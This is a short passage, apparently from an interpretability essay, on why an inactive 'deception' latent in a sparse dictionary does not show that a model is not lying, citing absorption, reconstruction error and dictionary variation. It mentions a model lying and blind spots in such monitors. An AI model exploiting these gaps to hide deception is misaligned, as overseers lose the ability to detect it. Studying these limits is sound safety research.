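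This defence works better for showing that something is present than for showing that it is absent. Suppose we check whether a model is lying and find that a latent for deception is inactive. The model could still be lying, because a more specific latent may have absorbed this case, the relevant activity may be in the reconstruction error, or the dictionary may lack a latent that another random start would have produced. Training more dictionaries reduces that last risk only slowly. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine, about 35% of the latents in each still had no match in any of the other eight.
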